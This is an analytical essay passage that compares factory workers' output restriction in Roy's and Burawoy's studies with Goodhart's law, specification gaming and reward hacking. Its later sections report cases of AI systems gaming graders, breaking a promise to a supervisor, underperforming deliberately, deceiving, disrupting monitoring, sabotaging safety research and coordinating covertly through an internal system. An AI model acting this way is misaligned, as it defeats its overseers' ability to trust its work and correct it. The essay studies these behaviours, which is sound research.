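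In 1974 the sociologist Michael Burawoy did fieldwork in the same factory, which another company had since bought. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he reported that the operators still played the game of making out and still limited their output, by then to about 140% of the standard rate. Their fight with management over prices had eased. Burawoy argued that the game helped keep the workers in line, because people absorbed in playing it tend to accept its rules.

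Operators still kept to a ceiling under milder conditions, which suggests that habit and the game itself had some influence on them. But too much else had changed in thirty years for this to be the test Roy's study lacked, and the operators may still have expected a rate cut if they produced too much.

According to Chapoulie, Burawoy also seems to be the only one of the many people citing Roy who took any interest in the wartime setting. The setting matters most for goldbricking, which was safer when the company hardly ever dismissed anyone. The war can't fully explain the quota, because other people found the same behaviour in peacetime. The engineer Stanley Mathewson published *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* in 1931, when many managers still blamed the unions for slow work. In one of his cases, which Cardella and Depew quote, a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking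 plant found that he could easily beat the usual output. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, they would all have to match his output and the rates would fall.

Chapoulie thinks that later writers have been too quick to apply Roy's detailed findings to other workers and periods. He thinks the range of ways in which workers resist applies more widely, and notes that the historian Aimée Moutet found many of the same methods in French engineering works between the wars.

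## How good an analogue is the machine shop for Goodhart's law and specification gaming?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, about measures and targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

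Goodhart's own wording suits the machine shop better than Strathern's, which makes most people think of someone pushing a number up, as when a school drills its pupils for a test. Roy's operators mostly kept a number down, because management used it to set the price of their work.

### One count, two uses

The company paid the men by the count of accepted pieces, which it treated as a measure of useful work. It also used that count, together with the time-study man's timings, to judge how hard each job was and set its price.

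Roy has little evidence of men claiming pieces they hadn't made. Inspectors had to pass the pieces, and a kitty only changed the day on which a man turned a piece in. But Roy has a great deal of evidence that the men controlled what management could learn about a job from the figures. Mucha warned him that the time-study men were always watching the output records. Old Pete said he could easily have made $20 a day on some connecting rods when they timed him, so he ran the machine at its slowest speed. On a job making brackets, Mucha drilled 36 in a day and swore never to go above 40 until management retimed it, though he knew they were hoping for 100. Sokolsky, having finished his quota early, left the factory and had someone else clock out for him later, because his output per hour would otherwise have shown how quickly the job could be done.

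Another of Old Pete's stories shows the difference between ordinary error and Goodhart's law. He happened to have a lot of trouble with one job while it was being timed, and management gave him the $35 per hundred that it later cut. But if trouble during timing brings a good price, the men have a reason to have trouble on purpose, and then management can no longer learn much about the job from timing it.

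The next table compares what an operator could make in an hour (the potential) with what he turned in. On the first three jobs, Roy kept to the quota, and the potential is his best test pace. For the gears, it is his average pace the day after management set the price. For the hinge bases, it is McCann's later pace at the old price of 23 cents.

| Job | Could earn per hour | Turned in per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
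| Supports | $2.55 | about $1.25 |
| Pawls | $1.96 | about $1.25 |
| Pedestals | $1.71 | about $1.25 |
| Gears, before pricing | $1.59 | $0.64 |
| Hinge bases | $1.23 | $0.69 or less |

When the men were keeping to the quota, the figure in the records came to roughly this:

recorded earnings = the smaller of (what the job could pay) and $1.25

In the records, all jobs that could pay more than the ceiling look alike. By Roy's tests, the supports could pay 50% more than the pedestals, but a manager comparing the daily totals would have seen no difference. He would also have missed Roy's improvement. From March to August, Roy's pace while he was actually working rose from about $1.40 an hour to $1.68, but the amount he turned in on quota work stayed close to $1.27. Among jobs that seemed barely worth the effort, the records instead exaggerated small differences.

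Management probably knew there was slack in the shop, since bosses walked past idle men. But they could not tell from the figures how much slack a particular job had, which they needed to know to set its price.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between measure and goal. First, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Second, a link that holds in the normal range can fail at the extremes. Third, an intervention can disturb the causes behind the link. Fourth, in the adversarial kind, somebody with different goals breaks the link. The machine shop fits the fourth kind, and more specifically what they call adversarial misalignment, in which people act knowing how the authority will use the metric.

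Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect". The British in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. The breeders raised the number they were being paid for, whereas the drill operators lowered the number that would set their future pay. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers both cases, since it only requires that pressure on the measure destroys its relationship to the goal.

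The analogy with Goodhart's law has one gap. The law describes a regularity that held and then collapsed, but Roy never saw the shop at a time when recorded output did not affect prices. The closest evidence he has is from the gears and the hinge bases, on which someone later worked faster. The later speeds are good evidence that the earlier figures were a poor guide to capacity, but they don't show that the figures had ever been a good one.

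### Which behaviours count as specification gaming?

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its author intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples from AI. Many involve reinforcement learning, training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Researchers often call these cases reward hacking.

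In a well-known example, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

Unlike specification gaming, quota restriction lowers the score. The operator turns in fewer pieces than he could, all of them sound, and earns less that day, so he isn't gaming the daily count.

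The answer may change if we consider the operator's total pay over several weeks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected stand-in can never lower the expected true reward. Take total pay as the stand-in and total output, which the company wants, as the true reward. Suppose an operator has 20 days of pawls to make, can earn $1.96 an hour, and knows that one unrestricted day will permanently halve the price.

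- If he keeps to the quota, he earns 20 × $10.00 = $200.00.
- If he works at full speed throughout, he earns $15.68 on the first day and $7.84 on each of the other 19, which comes to $164.64.

By holding back, the operator earns 21% more and produces 36% less. The scheme was therefore hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, provided that the price cut was certain and that we count management's reaction as part of the operator's environment. The company counted pieces accurately, so he would not be exploiting a loophole in the count. The problem arose because the company also used the count to set the next price.

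Goldbricking on stinkers is a weaker match. Pay was flat below the base rate, so a learning system would have no incentive to raise output there, or to lower it unless its designers penalized effort. Roy's operators slowed down because drilling was tiring and they would rather talk or smoke.

The men who worked slowly on unpriced jobs, or to get a better price for the hinge bases, were trying to change the rule itself. Designers usually assume that a system cannot affect its own objective. When it can, the result may be what Krakovna and colleagues call "reward tampering". Their hypothetical example is a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations it can route them to more easily. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward tampering to a company that seeks to influence the legal process. "Tampering" is too strong a word for the slowdown on the hinge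 bases. It did win the operators a higher price, but they could not set the price themselves, and the managers knew the men were bargaining.

The closest match is Starkey's reported threat to make out on the hinge bases with pieces that would all be scrap. He had complained that the job needed accuracy to 0.0005, presumably of an inch, so a man could plausibly work faster by being less accurate. He would have produced the required number of pieces, but the company could have used none of them. However, the company credited only pieces that passed inspection, so the plan would have paid him nothing extra unless the inspectors missed the faults. He also announced it to the people he would have been cheating, to get a better price. Roy heard about the threat second-hand and does not record Starkey carrying it out, so it is weak evidence for the strongest part of the analogy.

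*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economics of work incentives to argue that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It builds on a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. Starkey's scrap fits the paper's argument, because counting pieces is easier than checking their accuracy.

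The quota doesn't fit specification gaming. If the inspectors had caught every bad piece and counted every good one, the men would have had the same reason to stop at $1.25. The designers of the Lego task could improve their reward by also requiring the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one. No extra requirement on the pieces would have got rid of the quota, because the men were worried about what management would do with an accurate count.

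### Does reward hacking need foresight?

Roy's operators thought ahead, distrusted management, had interests of their own and pressured one another to conform. Specification gaming can happen without any of this. Turning the block over scored well, so training reinforced that behavior, and the Lego arm did not have to anticipate how its designers would respond.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a more recent case involving much larger systems, in which several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had built an automatic scorer to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned the habit in training, and OpenAI then trained further models on the resulting answers. This could have happened without any model knowing that a scorer existed.

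It would be wrong to conclude that AI systems never take account of the scorer. Rogero describes early systems as finding their exploits more or less by accident, but many recent ones as reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader, the automated process that marks their work. He also reproduces results that METR, an independent evaluator, published in June 2025. METR found reward hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and tried several changes to the wording:

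| Change to the prompt | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests few attempts per prompt, so the differences between them may not mean much. But spelling out the designer's wishes did not solve the problem. The operators also knew what management wanted, so explaining the goal again would have been a poor remedy in both cases.

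These results do not establish why the models cheated. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a system can learn to exploit a reward without representing reward at all. They tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards by changing that belief and observing the effect.

They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants it too, and follow the grader to please them.

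Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the test, a coding exercise, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
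| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version behaved honestly depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar widening in a second test, about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on, though the trend was strong in some tasks and uncertain in others. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which makes it less likely that the later models had simply become more suggestible.

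Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to reward hack. The same training also increased the shift in Kimi K2.5, but by much less, from 2 points to 15.

This is close to the experiment Roy said he would need on the fear of rate cuts. It also resembles how Roy learned about rate cuts, through Starkey's stories rather than a cut of his own. The late version of o3 was more like a drill operator than the Lego arm was, because its behaviour depended on its beliefs about whoever was judging the work.

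But those beliefs were about what the grader rewards now, whereas the operators worried about what management would reward next month, after seeing this month's figures. In the experiment, a high score didn't lead to a harder target, so it tells us little about whether a model would hold back for the operators' reason. The nearest AI counterpart to the quota is deliberate underperformance on tests. Højmark and colleagues mention one model that handed in a worse answer than it could have because a perfect score might look suspicious.

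The experiment also leaves open whether the models had anything like the operators' separate interests. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because the two look the same under supervision. The drill operators' motives are clear, because they said they wanted money, rest and a tolerable evening.

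Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack can change a model's behaviour well beyond the original task. According to Rogero, models that had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that the hacks were acceptable worked better, although researchers do not fully understand why. Roy did not study whether men who learned to restrict output became less honest in other ways, so his study provides no comparison for this finding.

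Some AI systems have worked together, as the operators did. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages and coordinate. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. These models appear to have cooperated to succeed at their tasks, whereas the operators cooperated to turn in less work than they could.
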